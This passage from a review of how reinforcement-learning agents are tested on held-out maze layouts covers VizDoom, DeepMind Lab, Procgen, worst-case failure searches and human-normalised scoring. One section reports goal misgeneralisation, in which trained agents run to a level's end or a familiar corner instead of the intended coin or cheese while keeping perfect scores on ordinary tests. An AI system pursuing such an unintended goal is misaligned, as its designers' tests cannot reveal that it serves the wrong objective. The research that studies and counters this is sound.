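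The design of the mazes might explain the difference. Kruskal's algorithm leaves a single route between any two cells, so an agent that has memorised the route has a large advantage over one that must search, and every wrong branch uses up some of the 500 steps. Where 40% of the walls are missing, many routes lead to the exit and searching takes fewer steps. The RandomMazes generator also mixes 23 sizes, while each VizDoom agent encountered only one. No experiment has varied these features separately, so this explanation remains a guess. Still, the figure of 256 may not apply to another generator, and the 1,000 maps used by Dhiman and colleagues may not have been enough.

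In a third game, CoinRun-Platforms, adding training levels raised the held-out score even after the gap between training and held-out scores had closed. The agent collects coins scattered over a large level. With 25,600 training levels, it scored 12.2 on both training and held-out levels. With unlimited training levels, its held-out score rose to 15.9, about 30% higher.

The same group then built Procgen, the suite of 2D games that Keshari later re-examined. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each of its 16 games and found that closing the gap between training and held-out levels took as many as 10,000 levels. In many of the games, adding levels beyond some point also raised the score on the training levels, whereas a network that only memorized its levels would do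 worse as their number grew. Cobbe and colleagues think that agents learn skills on the easier levels in a large set and then use them on the harder ones.

Procgen's recommended training set has only 500 levels, or 200 in the easy version. This is close to the point where generalisation begins, so it leaves a clear gap between training and test performance for new methods to reduce. Beeching and colleagues had the opposite aim and used enough training mazes that adding more made no difference. A large gap on Procgen and a small one on the VizDoom mazes partly reflect these choices, so comparing the gaps reveals little about the agents.

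Cobbe and colleagues also tried giving agents levels in a fixed order, as in a traditional video game, where the player moves on after completing each one. The agents became competent over the first several levels of most games. When the researchers shuffled the order at test time, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

### Holding out sizes and stimuli

All these tests draw the held-out layouts from the generator that produced the training layouts. Fortunato and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent's memory would still work when the task made greater demands on it. They assembled 13 tasks, some in DeepMind Lab and others in the Unity engine, and gave each task four sizes:

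| Size | Use |
|---|---|
| Small | training |
| Medium | test between the training sizes ("interpolation") |
| Large | training |
| Extra-large | test beyond the training sizes ("extrapolation") |

"Size" means whatever makes the task harder to remember, such as the length of a delay, the number of objects or the dimensions of an arena. Both tests also change what Fortunato and colleagues call the stimulus, which is the set of colours or pictures in most tasks and the region where the goal can appear in the navigation tasks.

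Raw scores from the different sizes can't be compared directly. In one task the agent sees a series of pictures and has to remember which way to look for each. It earns a point per correct answer, and an episode has 50 questions in training, 40 in the interpolation test and 75 in the extrapolation test. The main agent scored 50.0, 40.0 and 74.3. Its score goes down in the easier test and up in the harder one, although it answered nearly every question correctly throughout. (The published settings give 50 questions for both training sizes, so the 40 of the "interpolation" test doesn't lie between them. One of the figures may be a misprint.)

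Human players did these tests too, and scored 50, 40 and 75. Beside those figures, the agent's scores are easy to read.

### The procedural maze

One of the navigation tasks takes place in procedurally generated DeepMind Lab mazes. In each 120-second episode, the agent returns to the goal from random starting points as often as it can, as in the mazes of Mirowski and colleagues. The agent trained in mazes of 11×11 and 21×21 units with the goal somewhere in the northern half, and was tested in mazes of 15×15 and 27×27 units with the goal in the southern half.

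Fortunato and colleagues compared nine designs. The simplest with any memory had a recurrent network, which carries a short-term memory from step to step. Their main design, the Memory Recall Agent, added a searchable store of earlier moments in the episode and practised predicting what it would see next. A variant with the same store practised reconstructing its current input instead. Average rewards per episode were:

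| Player | Training (11×11 and 21×21, north) | Test (15×15, south) | Test (27×27, south) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory only | 463 | 27 | 7 |
| Memory Recall Agent | 546 | 41 | 14 |
| Reconstruction variant | 655 | 50 | 57 |
| Human | 364 (small), 104 (large) | 198 | 86 |
| Random | 7.8 (small), 2.0 (large) | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The human totals all fit a reward of 10 points per visit to the goal, the value Mirowski and colleagues used in their earlier DeepMind Lab mazes. If that was the reward here too, people reached the goal about 20 times per episode in the 15×15 mazes, and the Memory Recall Agent reached it about four times.

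The agent's score fell 93%, from 546 in the training mazes to 41 in the 15×15 test mazes. Greater difficulty alone is very unlikely to explain this, because the human score fell only 15%, from 234 to 198. The 234 is the average of the human scores for the two training sizes, (364 + 104)/2, since the agent's training episodes were an even mixture of both.

A human-normalised score puts the comparison in one number by setting random play at 0 and the human reference at 100:

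100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

For the Memory Recall Agent in the 15×15 mazes, this gives 100 × (40.6 − 3.9)/(198 − 3.9) = 19, about a fifth of the human score. In training, the same calculation gives about 236, more than twice the human score. In the 27×27 mazes, the agent's normalized score was 15. Human scores there were 63% below the training average, so the agent's raw score of 14 points partly reflects difficulty that people also met.

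Human scores are an imperfect baseline for this purpose. Each human figure in the maze averages only five episodes, and the 198 has a standard error of 25. That error is far too small to explain the agent's shortfall, but people also have a lifetime of experience looking for things in unfamiliar places, and may find a large maze hard for different reasons than a network does. An agent trained on 15×15 mazes with southern goals would be a cleaner reference, like the maze specialist that Jestel and colleagues trained for their robot, but Fortunato and colleagues did not train one.

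For each training run, the researchers took the test scores from the point where the smoothed training score peaked. They also tuned their settings on the training tasks. Because no decision depended on the held-out scores, the experiment didn't need a validation set. Choosing the peak does make the training scores look slightly better than they would at a random point.

The reconstruction variant's apparent success in the largest mazes is uncertain. It scored 57 points there, with a standard error of 24, and 50 points in the smaller test mazes, with a standard error of 25. The three training runs evidently produced very different agents.

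### Two changes at once

Every test maze differed from the training mazes both in its size and in the position of the goal. For the Memory Recall Agent, the experiment fills only half of the possible combinations:

| Maze size | Goal in the north | Goal in the south |
|---|---|---|
| 11×11 and 21×21 | 546 (training) | no test |
| 15×15 | no test | 41 |
| 27×27 | no test | 14 |

An agent that can handle mazes of any size but has learned to search only the northern half would fail in 15×15 mazes with southern goals. An agent that searches everywhere but gets lost in sizes it wasn't trained on would also fail there if 15×15 was a new size, and the two scores could be identical. Testing both agents in 15×15 mazes with northern goals would distinguish them, because only the first would do well.

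The goal's position is a more likely cause of the failure than the maze's size, because the agent had mastered mazes both smaller and larger than 15×15.

A second navigation task, set in an empty arena with no walls and an invisible goal, supports this reading. In training, the goal was in the north-western or south-eastern quarter, and in the tests it was in one of the other two. In the medium-sized arena, random play found the goal 0.15 times per episode. The reconstruction variant, which had scored 12.4 in training, scored 0.08. An agent that was merely confused by the new size should do about as well as random play, so one that does clearly worse is probably searching in the wrong place.

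The human reference is least reliable in this arena. In the extra-large version, people averaged 0.30 finds over ten episodes, with a standard error of 0.30. Those figures match one episode with three finds and nine with none, so a human-normalised score for that test would rest on a single episode.

In a third task, with fixed buildings and a visible goal, people scored about the same in training (23.6) and in the medium-sized test (23.5). The Memory Recall Agent fell from 32.5 to 12.7, but the reconstruction variant fell only from 36.0 to 25.2, still above the human score. The split is therefore manageable for some designs, though not all, even when the goal moves to a region where the agent has never found it.

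Fortunato and colleagues conclude that the generalisation gap tended to widen as tasks became harder. The procedural maze is an exception. It was the easiest of the 13 tasks by training score, yet the Memory Recall Agent lost more than nine-tenths of its human-normalised score in the tests. Agents may have earned high training scores in the maze partly by learning that goals were always in the north, which would have hurt them in the tests.

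### One change at a time

Some later studies vary a single feature. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) trained a VizDoom agent among walls with three textures and tested it with three new ones. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025) trained Doom agents for combat on one map, then tested them on two other maps and on two copies of the training map with different textures on the walls or floor. Because the copies have the same layout as the original, a fall in score on them can only come from the change in appearance.

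*Wan-R1* (2026) separately tested a video model, which is not an embodied agent, on harder mazes and on unfamiliar textures. After training only on easy mazes, the model reached 96.2% precision on hard 3D mazes. With new textures, it matched the correct solution exactly in 79.2% of cases. Because the two figures use different measures, they can't be compared to determine which change hurt performance more.

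In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) varied the number and length of corridors in a task without images. The agent walks through a chain of corridors, and a signal at the start of each indicates which way to turn at the end. An agent with a memory that fades at set rates could handle more corridors than in training if they were all the same length. An agent with a standard recurrent memory (LSTM), trained on corridors of random length up to 5, also had some success with corridors of length 10. A test that changed number and length together would not have shown this difference.

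This study uses "interpolation" to mean testing with fewer or shorter corridors than in training, whereas Fortunato and colleagues used it to mean testing on sizes between two training sizes.

### Twenty maps, or five

The number of training layouts an agent needs also depends on the information it is given. Zhao and Wong (2024), in *Learning to Navigate in Mazes with Novel Layouts using Abstract Top-down Maps*, trained DeepMind Lab agents on only 20 mazes of each size and tested them on 20 others. The agent received an overhead map with the start and goal marked, plus its own position, direction and speed as numbers, and never had to interpret a camera image. It still had to learn how its position in the 3D maze corresponded to a place on the map, but the map-reading agent of Brunner and colleagues had to find its place on the map during tests without being given its position.

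In training, the goal was at most five cells away. For longer trips, Zhao and Wong planned the shortest route on the map and gave the agent a series of landmarks five cells apart. With these landmarks, their main agent crossed 16 of the 20 unseen 13×13 mazes from corner to corner, with an SPL of 0.63. A comparison agent that reacted to the map without planning ahead crossed nine, with an SPL of 0.28.

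Twenty mazes give only a rough estimate of each success rate. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 58% to 92% for the main agent and 26% to 66% for the other. But testing both agents on the same mazes allows a more sensitive comparison. The main agent solved all nine mazes that the other did, plus seven more. If the two were equally good, a split of seven to nothing would be about as likely as seven coin tosses all landing the same way, or 1 in 64.

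*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) trained agents on recorded movements from 5, 10, 20 or 40 maze layouts, with the whole maze visible from above. A method that learned to predict the results of its actions, and planned with those predictions, could handle unseen layouts after training on five. The other methods failed, and they got worse as the test layouts became less like the training ones. Both studies remove the need to explore, which is the main difficulty in RandomMazes and the VizDoom labyrinth, so their results with few training layouts are not evidence that 20 mazes would be enough for an agent with only a camera.

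### VizDoom and DeepMind Lab since 2025

Held-out layouts have not become universal on either platform. *EDELINE* (2025) tested its agent on five of VizDoom's default scenarios. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) copied three of DeepMind Lab's static mazes into a simple grid world and randomised only the start and the goal, much as researchers did in 2016. A two-colour task in VizDoom is still used to test memory, but *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) describes it as taking place in a single room with no maze. These choices suit studies of memory or learned simulation, but the resulting scores don't measure whether an agent can succeed in a new layout.

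Memory Maze, a more recent 3D environment, generates a new maze for every episode. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) used it to compare several versions of an agent on the same 48 combinations of layout, target and starting point. Each version had twelve training runs in 9×9 mazes and six in 13×13 mazes, compared with three in each of the 2019 studies, so chance variation in any single run affects the results less.

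Other researchers now hold out the whole of VizDoom. *Game-TARS* (2025) tested a general game-playing model on VizDoom, which it had not been trained on, and *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) did the same with several models, averaging the reward over 50 episodes on each map. The maps are new to such a model, but so are the controls, graphics and rules, and any of these could cause a low score. To find out whether the layout caused it, researchers would have to train the model to play the game and then test it again on new maps.

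## Failures that an average over test layouts hides, 2018–2025

Beeching and colleagues' agent for the smallest VizDoom mazes found the exit in 99.5% of held-out episodes. An agent with such a score can still have a serious fault. Its few failures may all come from one kind of maze in which it never succeeds, a fault demonstrated in DeepMind Lab. Or it may have learned to go to a place where the goal happens to be in every layout the generator makes, in both training and testing, a fault demonstrated in 2D games.

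### Searching for the worst maze

Suppose two agents each succeed in 99.9% of episodes. Agent A fails once in 1,000 attempts in any maze. Agent B always fails in one maze out of every 1,000 and always succeeds in the rest. A test with one episode on each of 64 mazes cannot distinguish them, and it has a 94% chance of including none of the mazes where B fails. The difference matters to anyone who uses the agent in one place for a long time, because A will fail there occasionally, while B will either always succeed or always fail.

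To find faults like agent B's, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues took agents whose average score on generated DeepMind Lab mazes matched that of people, and searched for mazes in which those agents did badly (*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*). The DeepMind article *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the technique as derivative-free optimisation, which needs only the agent's score. Such a search typically tries variations on a maze, keeps those with the lowest average reward and varies them again.

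The search found mazes in which the agents almost always failed to reach the goal. Kohli and colleagues plot the failure probability of each maze, which is low for most mazes and close to 1 for a small fraction. Random sampling almost never finds a maze in that fraction.

Ruderman and colleagues could remove many of the walls from the mazes where agents failed, and the agents still failed, even in mazes the researchers call surprisingly simple. Other agents often failed in the same mazes, including some with very different network designs. The fault therefore probably comes from something the agents shared, such as the kinds of maze they trained on, and switching to another agent with an equally good average may not remove it.

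A search like this shows that agents fail on some mazes, but not how common those mazes are, because it selects for failure. The generator may not even be able to produce the simplified mazes. If it can't, they come from a different distribution, and agents that fail on them could still score near-perfectly on the generator's own mazes.

### How many random tests a rare failure needs

If an agent fails with probability p in each randomly drawn test, the chance that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)^n. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 tests, this gives:

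| Random tests | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 64 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 20,000 | 13.5% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% |
| 46,000 | 1.0% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956 tests,

or roughly 3/p. The same rule works in reverse. An agent that never fails in 1,000 random tests may still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the failures depend on the layout, each test also needs a fresh layout.

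Measuring the failure rate takes far more tests than finding one failure. With n tests and a failure rate of p, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so an estimate accurate to within 10% needs around 100 failures. This agent fails about once in 10,000 tests, so 100 failures would take about a million tests.

### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found a way to reach rare failures with far fewer episodes. They worked with a simulated racing car and a simulated human body. The car drives on randomly generated tracks, so its test resembles a held-out maze test, and it fails if it hits a wall. The body starts in a random standing pose and fails if it falls over. After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, the agent controlling the body fell only once in about 110,000 episodes.

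Failures this rare provide almost no data to learn from, but the same agent had failed much more often earlier in its training, and the training program had recorded those episodes. Uesato and colleagues used them to train a second network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, because running the agent is much slower than drawing tracks or poses. They repeated this until the agent failed.

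These are the medians over five agents for each task:

| Task | Episodes to a failure, random tests | Episodes to a failure, guided search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The reductions are medians of the five separate ratios, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the other two columns. The time saving is smaller because the second network also has to be trained. For the standing task, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure, while the guided search took 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor.

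The method relies on the early and finished agents failing in similar situations. The predictor only has to rank tracks by risk, not estimate how often the finished agent fails. If sharp bends cause most crashes at every stage, an early agent that crashes 100 times as often supplies 100 times as many examples of dangerous bends. The search would miss a weakness that only the finished agent has. Replaying the starting conditions of old failures is even easier, and for a typical standing agent it found a failure in about 10,000 episodes. For one of the five standing agents, it found none because the agent had learned to cope with every pose from which it had once fallen.

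Unlike a pure worst-case search, this approach can also estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use. The tester deliberately picks risky layouts too often and then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If the generator produces layout c with probability p(c) and the tester picks it with probability q(c), the estimate over n tests is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ F · p(c)/q(c),

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose one maze in 1,000 contains a long spiral corridor, and a tester makes half of 200 test mazes spirals. The agent fails in 40 of the 100 spirals and in none of the others. The raw failure rate is 20%, but each failure in a spiral counts only 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 40 × 0.002/200 = 0.0004, or one failure in 2,500 episodes.

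With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the standing agent's failure rate to within a factor of three, at 95% confidence. Random testing needed 510,000. On the driving task the figures were 750 and 11,000. (Their appendix puts the chance that 2/p random tests show no failure at over 50%. The correct value is the 13.5% in the table above, so random testing is somewhat less wasteful than the appendix implies.)

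Uesato and colleagues also tried to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of a standing agent, saved at different points in its training. After random testing, 36 had never fallen, so the test could not rank those 36. The guided estimates led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version would not have been a safe choice either.

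Training the car on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test reduced its failure rate about twentyfold. Having the car always take the most probable action during the test roughly halved the rate.

### Reaching the goal for the wrong reason

The second fault can leave the success rate at 100%, however many layouts the tester draws. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated it in CoinRun, a 2D platform game by Cobbe and colleagues. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

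They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. An agent that gets stuck or wanders about in the new conditions has a different problem, a failure of capability. All of Langosco and colleagues' environments are 2D, so none of their agents is embodied. They changed three other tasks in similar ways:

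| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, moved goal | cheese always in the top right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the corner |
| Maze, two objects | goal is a yellow line | a red line and a yellow gem | went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys; reward for opening chests | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

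In the two-object maze, the training reward does not determine whether colour or shape should matter, so going to the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to go to lines. An agent can also learn an unintended goal that does not match the intended one perfectly. For example, collecting keys was a good strategy while chests were plentiful, and an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests, which may make keys easier to learn about.

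A same-generator test cannot detect any of this. Call the policy that goes to the coin π₁ and the policy that goes to the end of the level π₂. In every layout c that the training generator can produce, the coin is at the end, so

R(π₁, c) = R(π₂, c).

The two policies therefore have the same average and the same generalisation gap over any set of held-out levels, however large. A worst-case search also fails to tell them apart if it stays within the generator's layouts, because none of those layouts has the coin anywhere else.

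The DeepMind Lab agents of Fortunato and colleagues may be a 3D case. They probably kept searching the north when the goals had moved south, but the published scores don't show where the agents went.

### A test that separates two goals

To tell the two policies apart, a tester needs layouts in which they lead to different places, and has to record where the agent ends up. The success rate alone is not enough. Suppose two agents trained on corner goals each find 30% of the goals in mazes where the goal has moved:

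| Outcome | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 30% | 30% |
| Went to the old corner instead | 65% | 5% |
| Reached neither | 5% | 65% |

Agent C can find its way through new mazes but usually heads for the wrong place. Agent D mostly can't find its way at all. C probably needs training with goals in more places, while D needs more practice at mazes.

The 30% should also be compared with a baseline, since an agent heading for the corner will sometimes run into the goal by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often their CoinRun agents would have missed the coin if it had been invisible. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this, so they were not ignoring it completely.

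More than one wrong goal can explain the same path. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent kept going through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions just in front of the wall. The agent's actions pointed to one wrong goal, moving right, and its reward predictions pointed to another, reaching the wall.

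Langosco and colleagues also tried to distinguish wrong goals from lost skills mathematically. They compare whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule with no goal. If the score is low but the first explanation makes the path more probable, they classify the fault as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, against about 7% for the path of an agent that had got stuck. The method requires a list of all the goals the agent might have, which is easy to write for a grid but impractical for a large environment.

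A more practical version keeps the walls and starting point of one maze and moves only the goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 122 copies of a 2D maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. They then coloured each square on a map of the maze by the agent's score when the cheese was there. An agent that has learned to go to one corner scores well when the cheese is in that corner and badly when it is elsewhere. The same test would work in DeepMind Lab or VizDoom.

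### Training against the layouts that expose the fault

Varying the goal's position during training also reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In their maze, widening the corner area where the cheese could appear helped more gradually, and the agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

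Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why an agent may learn the wrong goal even when a small share of training layouts distinguish it from the right one. Suppose the cheese lies in the corner in 99% of training mazes and elsewhere in 1%. An agent that always goes to the corner succeeds in at least 99% of the mazes, and an agent that always finds the cheese succeeds in all of them. Ordinary training maximises average success, but never perfectly, so it may produce the agent that goes to the corner. They prove that this can happen, though not that it will, whenever the share of distinguishing layouts is no larger than the amount by which training falls short of the best possible average.

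Their remedy replaces the average with regret, the difference between the best achievable score on a layout and the agent's score there:

regret(π, c) = max R(π′, c) − R(π, c), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

Minimax regret training aims to minimize a policy's largest regret on any layout. If a success scores 1, the corner agent has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when the cheese is somewhere it never visits. Its largest regret is therefore 1, compared with 0 for the agent that finds the cheese. This gap stays the same however rare the layouts that expose the failure are, while the gap in average success rate is only one percentage point.

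Searching for low scores alone would work less well than searching for high regret, because it would turn up mazes with no route to the cheese, where every agent scores 0 and has nothing to learn. Regret in those mazes is also 0, so a search for high regret would not select them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy close enough to the minimax optimum does nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the allowed layouts. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the agent sees the whole layout. An embodied agent has to explore, so even the best one has some regret in an unfamiliar maze, which weakens the guarantee.

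In practice, a program estimates regret on many layouts and trains the agent more often on those with the highest estimates. A method called ACCEL also makes small random edits to these layouts to produce similar ones. The researchers tested two such methods in three 2D grid worlds, with revealing layouts making up between 0.001% and 10% of those available for training. Agents trained in the ordinary way on random layouts learned the intended goal in two of the tasks only when the share was about 10%, and in the third from about 1%. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%.

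ACCEL performed well in all three tasks, even at 0.001%, when it had the exact best score for each layout. Normally that score is unknown, and the program has to use the highest score the agent has achieved on the layout. With this substitute, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests. The agent rarely did well by chance in layouts with few chests, so the program underestimated the best possible score there and gave those layouts low priority.

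The method also needs a way to produce layouts that reveal the fault. If neither the generator nor the edits ever move the cheese, no maze can expose an agent that heads for the corner instead of the cheese. When edits could move the cheese, ACCEL could avoid the fault even though the generator never moved it.

### When rare failures can be ignored

One objection to worst-case testing is that the bad cases may never occur in use. For the mazes of Ruderman and colleagues, this objection is reasonable if the agent will only meet mazes from the same generator, each maze will be new, and a failure does about as much harm as a success does good. The average then measures what the user cares about, and a weakness that random sampling almost never finds hardly changes that average.

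The assumption about how much harm a failure does is often the weakest of these assumptions. If each success is worth 1 and each failure does K units of harm, an agent that fails with probability p is worth using only if pK is less than 1 − p. For an agent that fails once in 10,000 attempts, K must be below 9,999. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car with slightly more than one accident per 100 million miles would do more harm than good, but it would probably have no accidents in a million-mile test.

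Layouts that cause failures can also be rare in the generator's output but common in use. A generator that fills a grid with winding corridors will seldom produce a nearly empty room, but real buildings have many. For this reason, an agent that fails in simple mazes is more worrying than one that fails only in elaborate traps. Kohli and colleagues similarly argue that designers have to guard against failures that arise naturally as well as those an attacker arranges.

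For goal misgeneralisation, the objection holds only if the regularity in the training layouts will also hold wherever the agent is used. A warehouse robot that has learned to drive to the north wall will deliver every parcel correctly while the loading bay is there. If someone moves the bay, the robot may fail on every delivery. Its earlier success rate would not have revealed this fault, however many warehouses with a northern bay were in the test.

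## Comparing scores between VizDoom, DeepMind Lab and Obstacle Tower

On held-out layouts, Beeching and colleagues' VizDoom agent found the exit in 79.8% of episodes in 13×13 mazes, the Memory Recall Agent earned 41 points per episode in DeepMind Lab, and Nichol's agent completed 19.4 floors of Obstacle Tower. These results don't rank the three agents, because the tasks differ and so do the units:

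| Test | Score | Range | What a faster agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| VizDoom labyrinth | share of episodes in which the agent finds the exit | 0 to 100% | nothing, once it beats the time limit |
| DeepMind Lab procedural maze | reward, apparently 10 points per visit to the goal | 0 upwards | more visits, so more points |
| DMLab-30, a set of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks | average percentage of a human's score, capped at 100 | about 0 to 100% | a higher score, until it matches the human |
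| Obstacle Tower | floors completed | 0 to 100 | time to attempt more floors |

Even tests on the same platform can use different units. In *MazeExplorer*, a 2019 tool that generates training and test mazes for VizDoom, the agent has to collect a set number of keys, so its scores can't be compared with the labyrinth's success rates either.

Researchers can still compare two training methods across all three platforms by training both on each. If one method scores higher on all three, they can rank the methods without converting floors into points. Otherwise, the overall ranking depends on how much weight each platform gets. Researchers usually express each score as a percentage of a human's, but this unintentionally sets weights too.

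### How a weak human reference changes a ranking

DeepMind (2020) describes a human-normalised score of 100% or more as human-level performance or better, but how meaningful that description is depends on the human reference.

Suppose agent X earns 120 points in a maze task and completes 6 floors of a tower, while agent Y earns 80 points and completes 9 floors. Random play scores 0 in both. Their average human-normalised scores depend on the human players:

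| Human reference | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points, 15 floors | (60 + 40)/2 = 50 | (40 + 60)/2 = 50 |
| 160 points, 15 floors | (75 + 40)/2 = 57.5 | (50 + 60)/2 = 55 |
| 200 points, 12 floors | (60 + 50)/2 = 55 | (40 + 75)/2 = 57.5 |

The agents are the same in every row. A weak human player in one task magnifies every agent's normalized score on that task, so the task counts for more in the average and the agent that is better at it moves ahead.

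The human reference scores for Obstacle Tower vary by more than this. Nichol's score is 124% of the Unity employees' average on new towers but 65% of Choi's estimate for a human player.

### DMLab-30 and the capped mean

DeepMind released DMLab-30 in February 2018. *Scalable agent architecture for distributed training* (Soyer, Purves and Espeholt, 2018) describes tasks that range from foraging for mushrooms to following language commands and opening doors with keys. The tasks share one set of controls and one kind of camera image, so a single network can play them all. The human reference score is 10 points in one task and 389.5 in another, so an average of raw points would mostly reflect the tasks with large rewards.

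Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, trained a single network on all 30 tasks. IMPALA is a training system in which many copies of an agent play at the same time and send their experience to a central learner. The score was the capped mean:

capped mean = (1/N) · Σ min(1, (sₜ − rₜ)/(hₜ − rₜ)), summed over all N tasks.

Here sₜ is the agent's average reward on task t, rₜ is the reward for random play and hₜ is the human's. Five of the 30 tasks show how it works:

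| Task | Human | Random | IMPALA | Normalised | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select a described object | 389.5 | −0.1 | 593.1 | 152% | 100% |
| Find the goal, small maze | 267.5 | 7.7 | 252.5 | 94% | 94% |
| Find the goal, large maze | 194.5 | 3.1 | 125.3 | 64% | 64% |
| Laser tag, one opponent, large arena | 12.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 4% | 4% |
| Visual search | 78.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

These five have a capped mean of 52% and a plain mean of 63%. Over all 30 tasks, the best IMPALA agent had a capped mean of 49.4%, compared with 23.8% for A3C, an older training method. Without the cap, IMPALA's mean would be 52.8%, and the whole increase comes from three language tasks in which the agent beat the human.

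*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the cap prevents enormous scores in a few tasks from making up for failures elsewhere. An agent may earn such scores because it can react faster than any person. With the cap, it reaches 100% only by matching the human in every task.

The normalisation also makes some tasks more sensitive than others. One extra point of reward per episode adds 7.8 percentage points to the laser-tag score in the table, but only 0.4 to the small-maze score. A one-point error in the human reference has a similarly uneven effect.

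### What the capped mean hides

Once agents score above the human reference on a task, the cap hides the differences between them. *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares five training methods on DMLab-30. When the agent has to find a goal in a small maze, the methods' human-normalised scores range from 123.6 to 137.7. The cap would reduce all five scores to 100, although the differences are several times the reported errors. In the large version of the same task, scores range from 76.9 to 90.7, so the methods can still be compared under the cap.

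An average also conceals which tasks an agent is good at. Espeholt and colleagues trained 30 specialists, one per task, and their capped mean was 44.5%, about 5 points below that of the single IMPALA agent. The single agent earned more than the specialist in 19 tasks, less in eight and the same in three. In an outdoor foraging task with a fixed map, it earned 12.2 points and the specialist 34.7, close to the human's 36.9. Someone who needs an agent for that one map should choose the specialist, despite its lower place in the overall ranking. (Some of the 5 points also reflect better tuning. With the simpler tuning that the specialists had, the single agent scored 46.5%.)

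A score of zero may reflect the controls instead of the agent's ability. The first IMPALA agent had nine actions, none of which tilted the camera up or down. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, point out that a few of the tasks modelled on psychology experiments require tilting. They gave the agent 15 actions, including looking up and down, and it did much better than a nine-action agent they also trained. The missing actions probably explain the zero for visual search in the table above, since all five methods in the 2020 comparison scored about 100% on that task. The human player could presumably tilt the camera, so the normalised score compared a human and an agent with different controls.

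### Were the DMLab-30 levels held out?

Espeholt and colleagues report "test scores" from 500 episodes on each of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, but according to Hessel and colleagues, only two of those tasks have separate test versions. For the other 28, the agent was trained and tested on the same task. Some of these tasks generate a new maze in every episode, so the agent may be tested on layouts it hasn't seen, but at best these are new layouts from the same generator used in training.

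Hessel and colleagues give both averages for two agents. PopArt is their method of rescaling rewards so that no task dominates the training:

| Agent | Training score | Test score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA with 15 actions | 60.6% | 58.4% | 2.2 points |
| The same with PopArt | 73.5% | 72.8% | 0.7 points |

The differences are small, but only two of the 30 tasks have held-out versions, so the other 28 can add only noise. If the scores on those 28 tasks were the same in both columns, a 2.2-point drop in the average would mean a total drop of 66 points over the two held-out tasks, or 33 points each. For PopArt, the drop would be about 10 points each. A suite average is therefore a poor measure of the generalisation gap unless every task has a held-out version.

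Later papers often leave out the test versions. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* averages the rewards from a window of training episodes, and the 2020 comparison uses the last 5% of training. The amount of training also varies. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares its agent, trained for 10 billion steps, with an earlier agent called MERLIN, trained for 100 billion steps with a different algorithm. It warns that the two learning curves are not directly comparable.

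### How uncertain is a success rate of 80%?

Even within a single test, two scores may be too uncertain to rank. For a success rate p measured on n independent mazes, with one episode in each, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

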